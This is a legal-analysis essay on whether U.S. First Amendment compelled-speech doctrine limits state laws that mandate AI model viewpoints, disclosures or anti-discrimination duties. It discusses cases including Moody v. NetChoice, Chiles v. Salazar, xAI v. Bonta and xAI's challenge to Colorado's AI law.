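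The cable companies in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* had a better speech claim but still lost. Congress required them to carry local broadcast stations. In 1994, the Court held that choosing channels is a form of editorial judgment, so the rule needed a special justification. In 1997, it upheld the rule because Congress wanted to keep local broadcasters in business for households without cable, regardless of what the stations said.

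In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court most recently explained what separates these cases. A forced-access rule raises a First Amendment problem only if the objecting party is engaged in its own expression and the rule would alter or disrupt it. The parade organizers met that condition, but the mall owner and the law schools did not. *Turner* shows that a party can meet it and still lose if the government's reason is unrelated to the content of speech.

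The justices disagree about a third factor, the risk that the public will attribute the forced message to the party carrying it. The majority in *Moody* wrote that protection had never depended on this risk. Justice Alito replied that *PruneYard* and *FAIR* had depended on it. The disagreement probably matters less for AI than for social media, because a chatbot's answers all seem to come from one speaker. A reader of the *Miami Herald* would have seen Tornillo's name on his reply. But if a state ordered a chatbot to defend a tax policy, the defense would look like the chatbot's other answers, so a developer could show a risk of misattribution even on Justice Alito's view.

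### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The two laws in *Moody* date from 2021. Texas's law applied to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States and forbade them to remove, demote, label or otherwise disfavor posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Florida's law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. Among other things, it barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates and from acting against a news organization because of what it published. Both laws also required platforms to explain individual removals to users.

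NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, joined another industry group in challenging both laws before they took effect. District courts blocked them. The federal appeals court for Florida largely agreed, but the one for Texas held that moderating content was "not speech". The court added that even if moderation were speech, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

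The Supreme Court rejected both parts of that reasoning as they applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The platforms' written standards disfavored support for Nazi ideology and false claims of election fraud, among many other things. The platforms enforced these standards, and in one quarter of 2021 Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of what it classified as hate speech. Although individual users wrote the posts, the Court regarded the resulting feed as the platform's own expressive product, which Texas's law would have forced the platform to change.

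Texas defended its law as a way to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms. Its main sponsor had accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives. The Court found this pursuit of balance so closely tied to suppressing expression that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny. It therefore did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied. Texas also described its law as a ban on "viewpoint discrimination". The Court answered that the prohibition on such discrimination applies to governments and leaves private speakers free to prefer some views to others.

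The Court nevertheless sent both cases back to the lower courts, because NetChoice had brought facial challenges and nobody had determined whether the laws covered Gmail's filters, Etsy's customer reviews or payments on Venmo. Justice Barrett advised platforms to challenge such laws only as applied to particular services, and an AI developer should probably take that advice.

All nine justices in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts, but they disagreed on the reasons. According to Hudson (2024), Justice Alito called most of the majority opinion "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks unnecessary to the result. A state defending an AI law would make the same argument. But the majority wrote its discussion of Texas's law to guide those courts, so a judge would take a risk by ignoring it.

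Alito, joined by two other justices, would require more of a platform before treating its selection of other people's speech as expression. The platform would have to show that it exercises editorial discretion, that its selection makes a collective point, and that the material it is forced to carry affects its own message. He contrasted a poetry anthology, which expresses the editors' opinion of the poets, with a neighborhood directory that lists everyone who sends in a phone number. The developer of a general-purpose model might have trouble showing a collective point, for the reason Salib gives, unless it had trained the model on a detailed statement of values.

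### Editing a newspaper or designing a product

These precedents fit AI imperfectly, because most of them concern requirements to carry someone else's speech, and no outside author is seeking space in a chatbot's answers. A developer would argue that this makes its case stronger than Facebook's, because if arranging strangers' posts is expression, then deciding how a model should discuss abortion must be too.

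A system prompt works much like a newspaper's style guide, which tells reporters which words to use for contested subjects. The people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning do something like the job of newspaper editors, who send back drafts that don't meet the paper's standards. No court would let a state rewrite a newspaper's style guide on the theory that the guide is only an internal instruction. Barthold similarly argues that the Court's protection of editorial control "extends neatly to AI".

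The state's best answer is that most of this work is engineering. People buy a spreadsheet program to do calculations, not to learn its developer's views. Developers likewise fine-tune models so that the code they write runs and their summaries are accurate. This work involves value judgments, but so does designing a car, where engineers trade safety against price without expressing a message. Courts have also distinguished what software expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD encryption was speech, but it applied only intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did when run.

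Barthold replies that books and films are products too. A state can ban toxic ink in a book, but it can't use its power over product safety to change the book's argument. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that everything a model does resembles a book.

A court can use different analogies for different parts of a developer's work. The majority in *Moody* noted that the same institution can be expressive in one function and not in another. The law schools lost over recruiting, but a rule about what happened in their classrooms would have been a different case. Deciding how to make a model follow formatting instructions resembles product design, while deciding whether it should call a war unjust resembles editing. Value mandates target the second kind of decision, where the newspaper analogy works best. The state can still argue that the link between those decisions and any particular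 answer is too weak, which was Barrett's worry about AI.

### The argument Anthropic did not make

Özden avoids that weakness by arguing that the compelled speech occurs in the training process. The argument grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In its lawsuit, Anthropic accused the government of punishing it for its public statements about AI safety. Özden thinks the company could also have relied on *303 Creative*.

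Özden's argument begins with Anthropic's constitution, a document of about 30,000 words that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Writing it is speech in the ordinary sense. Özden argues that training a model on the document is expressive too, because researchers must judge when the model refuses too often or has become preachy. The finished work is the model's weights, which correspond to Smith's wedding website. Smith's message stayed protected when she turned it into computer code, and Özden sees no reason why Anthropic's should lose protection when training turns it into numbers. Forcing the company to write a different constitution and train a model on it would therefore be like forcing Smith to design a website for a wedding she opposed.

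On this theory, a court would not have to decide whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups had filed a brief that relied on *Barnette* and on Claude's answers. Özden sees a gap in that approach. If the government made Anthropic retrain Claude, then took the weights and ran the model itself, the answers might no longer be Anthropic's speech, but the company would still have been forced to create the model.

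One weakness in Özden's comparison is that a wedding website celebrates the wedding, whereas a model that carries out a surveillance task without objecting does not praise surveillance. The government could say it wanted a tool with fewer refusals and did not care what Anthropic believed. The argument would be stronger against a law that required a model to defend a position, because such a law would demand a message, which a claim under *303 Creative* requires.

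Özden also worries that the theory would protect too much. In one example, a company trains robot bodyguards to use deadly force against attackers, and they kill innocent people. A law against training a civilian AI to kill would face strict scrutiny. Özden proposes regulating the act instead, by prohibiting civilian robots from killing people. The company could then comply by adding a mechanical safety device, without changing the robots' written values. That works for robots but is much less useful for chatbots, whose answers consist of words. A filter that blocks a chatbot's opinion changes what it tells people just as retraining does.

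xAI has made a similar claim in court. In its suit against Colorado it argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and it cited *303 Creative* and *Moody* in asking for strict scrutiny, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

### Choosing the level of scrutiny

A court that finds compelled speech must decide how strong a justification the government needs. *303 Creative* offers little guidance because Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion treated the compulsion as simply forbidden, without stating a level of scrutiny. Özden assumes that the Court implicitly applied strict scrutiny. Three later decisions offer more guidance.

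The most important case is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided 8–1 on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. A 2019 state law barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to offer acceptance and assist with a gender transition. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and upheld it under the most lenient test. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech based on viewpoint.

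Gorsuch explained that a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling speech a "treatment". Courts review a law that burdens speech more leniently, as a regulation of conduct, in two situations. One is when the speech is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, as when someone offers contraband for sale. The other is when the law restricts an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires also prevents flag burning. An AI developer would use this passage against a state that called its value mandate a design standard.

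The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the stricter test instead of striking down Colorado's law itself, though SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the law would fail. NetChoice called the decision "a direct warning" to states whose AI bills require disclosures or restrict outputs. That somewhat overstates the decision's reach, because Chiles was a person speaking her own words, while a developer must first show that its model's outputs are speech. The Court also left in place the more lenient test for requirements to disclose uncontroversial facts.

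Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but thought a law that singled out a subject without favoring a side would raise "a different and more difficult question". That distinction could matter for AI. The Court has sometimes reviewed such laws less strictly when it saw no real danger that officials were suppressing ideas. Her examples included *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), which upheld a rule against registering another living person's name as a trademark without consent.

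The Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* gives states a different argument for easier review. Texas required commercial websites with sexual material that is obscene for minors to verify that visitors were adults. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally, and upheld it 6–3. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the law restricted protected speech based on its content and therefore required strict scrutiny (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

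A state might cite *Paxton* to argue that its value mandate also burdens speech only incidentally. It would have to explain why the decision applies beyond material that the state may lawfully keep from children. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* describes the decision as creating a category of "partially protected speech". A Cato Institute article, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, argues that the decision's reasoning must be limited to material harmful to minors. On either reading, *Paxton* could support an age check on a sexually explicit chatbot. It gives little support to a rule about a chatbot's politics, because no state may treat political opinion as obscene for anyone.

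*TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) also applied intermediate scrutiny, but because the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law solely to protect Americans' data. The government also wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating what users saw, which concerns the content of the feed, but the Court did not rely on that justification. A law about who owns an AI company or where it stores users' conversations could therefore get intermediate scrutiny, but a law whose only purpose is to change the model's opinions could not qualify on this basis.

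Foreign ownership may also weaken a developer's claim. In *Moody*, Barrett asked whether a platform keeps its First Amendment rights if executives abroad decide which views it will promote and American employees carry out those decisions. The same question would arise for a Chinese model sold in the United States. Even if its developer had no First Amendment rights, American users might claim a right to receive the model's answers.

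### A duty of political neutrality

A statute requiring every public chatbot to treat political questions neutrally would be content-based because it would apply only to political subjects. The state would argue that the law qualifies for the relaxed review Kagan described in *Chiles* because it favors no side. But Kagan limited that review to laws that pose no real danger of official censorship. Someone in the government would have to decide which answers were slanted, and officials have an obvious stake in how chatbots discuss them.

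The developer could also argue that a ban on taking sides is itself viewpoint-based. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), a public university refused to pay for printing a student newspaper because it promoted religious beliefs. The Court found viewpoint discrimination and rejected the idea that excluding a whole class of views makes a rule neutral. The argument is less certain for a chatbot statute that covers all political opinions, but such a statute would probably face strict scrutiny anyway because it singles out political speech.

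The level of scrutiny may not decide the case, because under either strict or intermediate scrutiny, the Court in *Moody* rejected the state's most natural justification, which is to produce a better balance of opinion. Arguing that AI companies are unusually powerful would not help, since the Court struck down the law in *Tornillo* despite the same complaint about newspapers. The state would need another purpose, as Congress had in *Turner*. It could enforce competition law against a dominant developer, or prosecute one that fraudulently advertised a slanted model as impartial, without imposing a general duty of neutrality.

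The duty might also leave users with less information. A developer facing penalties for slanted answers could have its model refuse political questions, much as the editors in *Tornillo* might have stopped criticizing candidates. Texas's lawyer described a similar result in *Moody* when he told the justices that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda but would break the law if it removed only the posts supporting the group.

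The state would have its best chance against a developer with no view of its own to protect. The mall owner in *PruneYard* lost partly because he wasn't expressing anything himself and didn't object to the leaflets' content. A company that has always told customers its model is an impartial tool would struggle to explain how a neutrality rule changes its message. It could answer that impartiality is itself an editorial policy, and that it wants to apply its own definition instead of the state's.

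### A duty to affirm a doctrine

A law that requires a model to endorse a doctrine is easier to judge. Özden imagines a "Patriotic AI Act" under which every model must support the administration's policies, express confidence in the president and steer users away from criticism of the government. The act would be viewpoint-based on its face. Under *Barnette*, the state may not prescribe an orthodoxy, and under *Wooley*, spreading an ideology is not a sufficient reason to compel speech. The act would fail strict scrutiny, and it would almost certainly fail intermediate scrutiny because its purpose is to control expression.

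The result does not depend on which doctrine the state prefers. In *Chiles*, Kagan considered the reverse of Colorado's law, a ban on counselors affirming a young client's identity, and concluded that it would be unconstitutional for the same reason. Likewise, if a state could not require chatbots to condemn diversity programs, it could not require them to defend those programs either. Showing that most experts accept its doctrine would not help the state. The majority in *Chiles* recalled that the American Psychiatric Association once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's theory, a state could have silenced counselors who disagreed at the time.

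A state might try to avoid these cases by requiring a separate message beside the chatbot's answer, clearly labeled as the state's opinion. The label would reduce the risk that users mistake the state's view for the developer's, but in *Pacific Gas & Electric* the utility did not have to distribute the consumer group's insert even though it carried a disclaimer.

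## When the state requires disclosure instead of a viewpoint

A state can avoid many of these precedents by leaving a model's answers alone and requiring the developer to publish facts about the model. Because the developer must write the disclosure itself, it can challenge the law without proving that the model's outputs are its own speech, which would otherwise be the hardest step in its case. The state still usually has a better chance of winning than it would with a viewpoint mandate, because courts review many factual disclosure requirements leniently.

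### The *Zauderer* test and its limits

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court sided with Ohio on that point. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because it informs consumers, so a business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its services. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to an interest such as preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

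A disclosure duty also leaves a company freer than a ban does. A developer that must name its training sources can keep using them.

But a required statement does not qualify for the lenient test just because it is true. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. It did so because asking for charitable donations is fully protected speech, not commercial speech. A developer will therefore argue that a disclosure about its model is not commercial speech either.

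*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed *Zauderer* further. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, even those that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. That rule failed even assuming *Zauderer* applied, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

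*NIFLA* did not settle whether a fact is controversial only when people dispute the fact itself, or also when it concerns a subject they argue about. The second reading would endanger many disclosure requirements for AI. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that reading in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). The court let Berkeley require phone retailers to tell customers about federal limits on radio-frequency exposure, even though people argue about whether phones are dangerous.

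### Disclosure that asks for an opinion

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, shows how a reporting duty can come close to a value mandate. Large social media companies had to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to disclose whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give figures on the posts they had flagged in each category. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, a ruling reported in JURIST's *X loses preliminary injunction request against California content moderation law* (2023). The bill's sponsor then called it "a pure transparency measure" in his office's *Author of AB 587 Issues Statement on Federal Court Decision* (2023).

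The Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), holding that the category reports were probably not commercial speech because they made a company state its views on politically fraught subjects in terms the state had chosen. Even a company that reports having no definition of "misinformation" takes a position of a kind. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that narrower rules would have kept consumers informed. For example, California could have asked whether a company moderated certain categories without making it define them, or asked for a sample of removed posts. In February 2025, the state settled the case and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

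In a brief supporting X, FIRE (2024) had argued that the law's express purpose was to pressure platforms into changing their moderation policies. Such a law may well have that effect, since a company that must send its definition of racism to a prosecutor has a reason to choose one the prosecutor will like. But motive is hard to prove, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about what the reports contained is easier to apply to an AI law.

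### Warning labels

A state can also write the message itself. California's AB 56, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires certain social media platforms to show young users a warning attributed to the Surgeon General. The warning, as quoted in MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels*, says that social media may benefit some young users but is linked to significant mental health harms and "has not been proven safe for young users". According to the National Law Review, users under 18 would see the warning when they first open a platform each day, again after three hours, and then every hour.

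NetChoice challenged the law in October 2026, arguing that it forces platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). Calvert agrees and calls such warnings subjective (*The Right Not to Speak*, 2026). California's position is clear from its support for a similar Colorado law, whose warnings the California Attorney General's office describes as "fact-based notices" (*Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado*, 2026).

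California can point out that the Surgeon General issued a warning, but that may not be enough in the Ninth Circuit. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the court blocked a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One version of the warning accurately reported that an international agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic, and mentioned that American regulators disagreed. The court found that this version still conveyed a disputed message. California's evidence on social media may be stronger than its evidence on glyphosate, where most regulators disagreed with the agency. But it is odd to treat "not proven safe" as a factual disclosure, because it would be true of almost anything that lacks decades of research.

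Courts elsewhere are considering the same question. A judge blocked Colorado's law, and the state appealed to the Tenth Circuit. AEI's *Government Compelled Speech and the Groundhog Dayification of Social Media Regulation* argues that states can give these warnings in their own educational campaigns. In its suit against Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) says the state has already issued two very different versions of its warning. Officials revise public health advice for good reasons, but two versions in quick succession make it harder to call either one uncontroversial. NetChoice also sued New York on November 13, 2026 (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

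The AI equivalent would be a banner above every chatbot reply warning that the model may promote a "woke" or "corporate" worldview. The developer could leave the model unchanged but would have to criticize it in the state's words.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, the types of data and the dates of collection. Developers must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defense systems. It has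 no penalty of its own, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a brief disclosure the next day. California argued that the company had no standing to sue, but Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. That was xAI's only success. On March 4, 2026, the judge refused to block the law while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported.

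xAI made three constitutional claims. The first relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can be property, and xAI said the law would destroy its own by showing rivals how it builds Grok. The judge found the claim too abstract. xAI had described what AI companies in general might keep secret, without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law demands any secrets. The company's better argument is that the law reaches back to models released before it existed, when developers had more reason to expect confidentiality.

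Second, xAI claimed that the law is too vague, partly because it does not define "dataset" or "data point". Judge Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, and that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics.

The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. The judge accepted that a duty to inform the public directly would ordinarily face strict scrutiny, but found that this duty probably concerned commercial speech, since the summaries help people decide which model to use. He therefore applied the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny, instead of *Zauderer*. He thought the law might well satisfy *Zauderer*, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. California thus prevailed at this stage under the stricter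 of the two tests, though narrowly. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood.

xAI also argued that California was trying to change Grok's opinions indirectly, by exposing the data behind them. The judge found nothing in the statute to support this. The phrase xAI quoted about biased data came from a labor federation that backed the bill. He accepted that some consumers might avoid a model because they thought its data politically slanted, and said they were entitled to. One of the twelve topics does come somewhat closer to *X Corp.*, because developers must state the purpose of any cleaning or modification of the data. A company that filtered out racist text would have to say why. Even so, it could explain itself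 in its own words, and the state does not ask what it considers racist.

xAI appealed. Its opening brief in May said that California had relied only on "consumer curiosity", which the trial judge had acknowledged is not a sufficient interest, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answered that transparency is "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported. The state also argued that the summaries help people work out where a model's biases come from, which gives xAI slightly more material for its claim about indirect influence. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, as Popular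 AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted. The trial court has paused its proceedings, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether to block one law temporarily, so the title of Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* is too strong. But the court's choice of test would bind trial courts in nine western states, including any that hear a challenge to SB 53, California's law on safety disclosures by the largest AI developers. The article reports fears that the appeal could lead to the end of other disclosure rules.

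### Four possible duties

A duty to publish the system prompt would be fairly easy to defend. The prompt already exists in the company's own words, and the state would not be choosing its subjects. Publication is also one way for vendors to meet the federal purchasing rules. The main objection would be the burden on the thousands of businesses that build services on other companies' models and write their own prompts. Those prompts may contain confidential instructions or security measures that publication would help people evade. A carefully drafted law would limit the duty to large public chatbots and allow redactions, as SB 53 does for trade secrets.

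The wording of a disclosure duty matters more when it covers a value specification such as Anthropic's constitution. A law could require developers to publish whatever specification they use. In 2022, the federal appeals court for Florida allowed a comparable duty on social media platforms to publish their moderation standards, although the Supreme Court later set that judgment aside in *Moody*. If the law instead required every developer to explain how its model treats abortion, immigration and gender identity, it would repeat the mistake of AB 587. A developer with no policy on abortion would have to invent one or publicly admit that it had none. Even a duty to publish an existing specification carries some risk, because a developer could call its specification an internal editorial policy. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making news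 sites publish details about the political ads they ran, even though the details were factual.

A political-bias score would be the hardest of the four to defend because it depends on someone's choice of questions and judgment of what a neutral answer is, even though the number looks factual. In a close precedent, *Book People v. Wong* (2024), Texas required booksellers to rate the sexual content of books they sold to public schools. A federal appeals court held that the ratings were neither factual nor uncontroversial because they depended on weighing many factors in context. A developer made to report that its model is "62% left-leaning" could make the same argument. The state would do better to require the model's unscored answers to a fixed list of questions, much like the sample of removed posts that the Ninth Circuit suggested in *X Corp.* The state could also run the test itself and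 publish the score under its own name.

Whether a model generated an image is usually a plain fact, so a duty to label outputs as AI-made is relatively easy to defend. But the label's required size and placement can still make the duty unlawful. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content. The law required a label on AI-made parody in text as large as any other in the video, and the label would have filled the screen in the plaintiff's parody of Kamala Harris. A small mark or hidden metadata would avoid that problem. A related California law, AB 2655, requires large platforms to police and label some altered political content. It was before the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, when the Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026) urged the court to reject it.

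Labels on text are harder to justify. If someone has a model draft a letter to the editor and then rewrites half of it, the label "AI-made" describes the result poorly. If the label must stay on the published letter, the disclosure comes from a citizen talking about politics rather than a company describing its product. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not make a woman put her name on leaflets opposing a school tax. A rule requiring her to disclose who or what had helped write them would face a similar objection.

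## Anti-discrimination and harm-prevention laws challenged as value mandates

Many laws that affect a model's answers aim to prevent a harm, such as an unfair job rejection or a fake nude photograph, without dictating an opinion or requiring a disclosure. The developer has to work out how to comply, and usually can do so only by changing what the model produces. For example, a rule against helping people build bombs changes a model's answers about chemistry, and a rule against biased lending changes what it tells a bank about borrowers. States could hardly regulate AI if every such law counted as a value mandate, but exempting them all would let a legislature suppress any opinion by calling it harmful.

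### Conduct and message

The First Amendment lets a state regulate conduct even when the rule incidentally limits what people can say. The Supreme Court gave the standard example in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but the ban is still a regulation of conduct.

*Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973) is a closer precedent for AI because it involved a company that helped other businesses hire. Pittsburgh banned sex discrimination in employment and barred anyone from aiding it. A newspaper there printed help-wanted advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The Court voted 5–4 to uphold an order to stop this practice because an advertisement for a job reserved for men proposes an illegal transaction. It added that the newspaper could still publish whatever it liked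 about the ordinance or about sex preferences in employment.

A state can't turn speech into conduct just by calling it conduct. Florida's 2022 "Stop WOKE" law prohibited employers from requiring workers to attend training that endorsed any of eight ideas about race and sex. Florida argued that it was regulating mandatory meetings, not speech. In *Honeyfund.com v. Governor of Florida* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected that argument because employers could still hold mandatory meetings to attack the same ideas. Officials could find a violation only by checking which side the trainer took, whereas the violation in the Pittsburgh case was denying jobs to women.

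Looking for a harm separate from the opinion is a useful test, but it does not settle every case. The Massachusetts law in *Hurley* was an ordinary ban on discrimination by businesses open to the public, and it was unconstitutional only as applied to a parade. An AI law could likewise be valid for a program that ranks job applicants but not for a chatbot that discusses affirmative action.

### What Colorado's SB 24-205 required

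Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 less than a month after its introduction in April 2024. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. These decisions had to concern education, employment, lending or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

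Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The duty covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". Developers also had to give deployers, the businesses that used their systems, documentation of those risks and of the steps taken to reduce them, and publish a summary on their websites. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers. Deployers had separate duties, including impact assessments.

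A developer that met the documentation requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations. He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". That overstates the difference, because federal employment law since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) has also prohibited some practices that disadvantage a protected group without justification, even if the employer meant no harm. This is known as disparate impact. Colorado's law was more unusual in placing a duty on the company that made the tool.

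### xAI's claims and Colorado's best answer

xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It brought six claims, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

xAI's main free-speech claim, based on *303 Creative* and *Moody*, is that the duty of care would force it to change expressive choices it made in developing Grok. It adds that users would lose "statistically accurate explanations" and candid analyses whenever these might contribute to a worse outcome for a protected group. In a second claim, xAI argues that the required disclosures are compelled speech.

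The commerce claim is that Colorado was regulating a company with no offices in the state, since the law applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

Colorado has not had to answer these claims in court, but the text of the law suggests that its best defense is that the law governed decisions about people's jobs, loans and homes. Nobody's application would depend on Grok's answer to a question about whether affirmative action was fair, but if a bank asked Grok to rate mortgage applicants, a discriminatory rating could contribute to an unlawful refusal, much as the newspaper's columns contributed to unlawful hiring in Pittsburgh.

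Some facts in xAI's complaint support this defense. The company's consumer terms forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about credit, employment or housing, so Colorado could argue that these were not intended uses of the public chatbot. The terms for business customers do not expressly ban such uses, and xAI says it is gaining customers that will use Grok in lending, insurance and housing. On this reading, the duty of care would have applied mainly to what xAI sold to those businesses.

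xAI could respond that its consumer and business products run on the same model, so retraining it for a bank would also change what it tells everyone else. Colorado would point out that a developer can fine-tune a separate version for banks or give it a different system prompt. A court would need evidence about how well those methods work and what they cost.

The state's position is weaker on the law's definition of "substantial factor", which included using AI to generate "any content" about a person that then served as a basis for a consequential decision. xAI gives the example of a judge who uses AI to make a spreadsheet of law clerk applicants with their schools and grades. The law might have covered this even though it creates no obvious risk of bias. The definition could also have covered a written assessment of a candidate's essay on prison reform, which is much closer to ordinary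 speech than a credit score is. Colorado could have strengthened its case by limiting the duty to scores, rankings and recommendations.

xAI also claims that the law made developers endorse Colorado's views on diversity. The exemption for diversity efforts is poor evidence of that. It allowed a business to widen its pool of applicants, but it did not require any business to do so or any model to praise the practice. The exemption may raise a question of equal treatment, but it did not compel anyone to say anything.

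Finally, xAI argues that the state did not need the law because state and federal statutes already prohibit intentional discrimination in these fields. This is a serious argument under strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means. Colorado could respond that those statutes mostly regulate employers, lenders and landlords, who may not know why a model they bought ranks one applicant above another, and that the developer is better placed to find out.

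### The Justice Department and the April 27 order

The U.S. Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to intervene in equal protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important. Proskauer (2026) noted that the intervention was apparently the government's first attempt to have a court strike down a state AI law since the president's December 2025 order on the subject.

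The department relied on equal protection instead of free speech. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its two arguments. The first is that the law compelled discrimination, because a developer worried about unequal results would have to consider race and sex when adjusting its model. The second is that the diversity exemption authorized discrimination.

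Neither argument depends on whether a model's outputs are speech, so a state could win on every First Amendment question and still lose the case. The first argument has some support in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit, and that fear of one was not enough. But the Court decided the case under a statute and left the constitutional question open. A ruling that disparate-impact duties are themselves unconstitutional would endanger employment and housing laws unrelated to AI.

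No court has ruled on any of this. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on the day the department intervened, it joined xAI and Colorado in asking the court to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the joint motion on April 27. His order bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet requested.

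Judge Chung reasoned that a pause would save the parties money, promote efficiency and harm nobody. He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win. The order was based on an agreement that Colorado had signed, so it does not prove that the state's law was unconstitutional.

### What Colorado enacted instead

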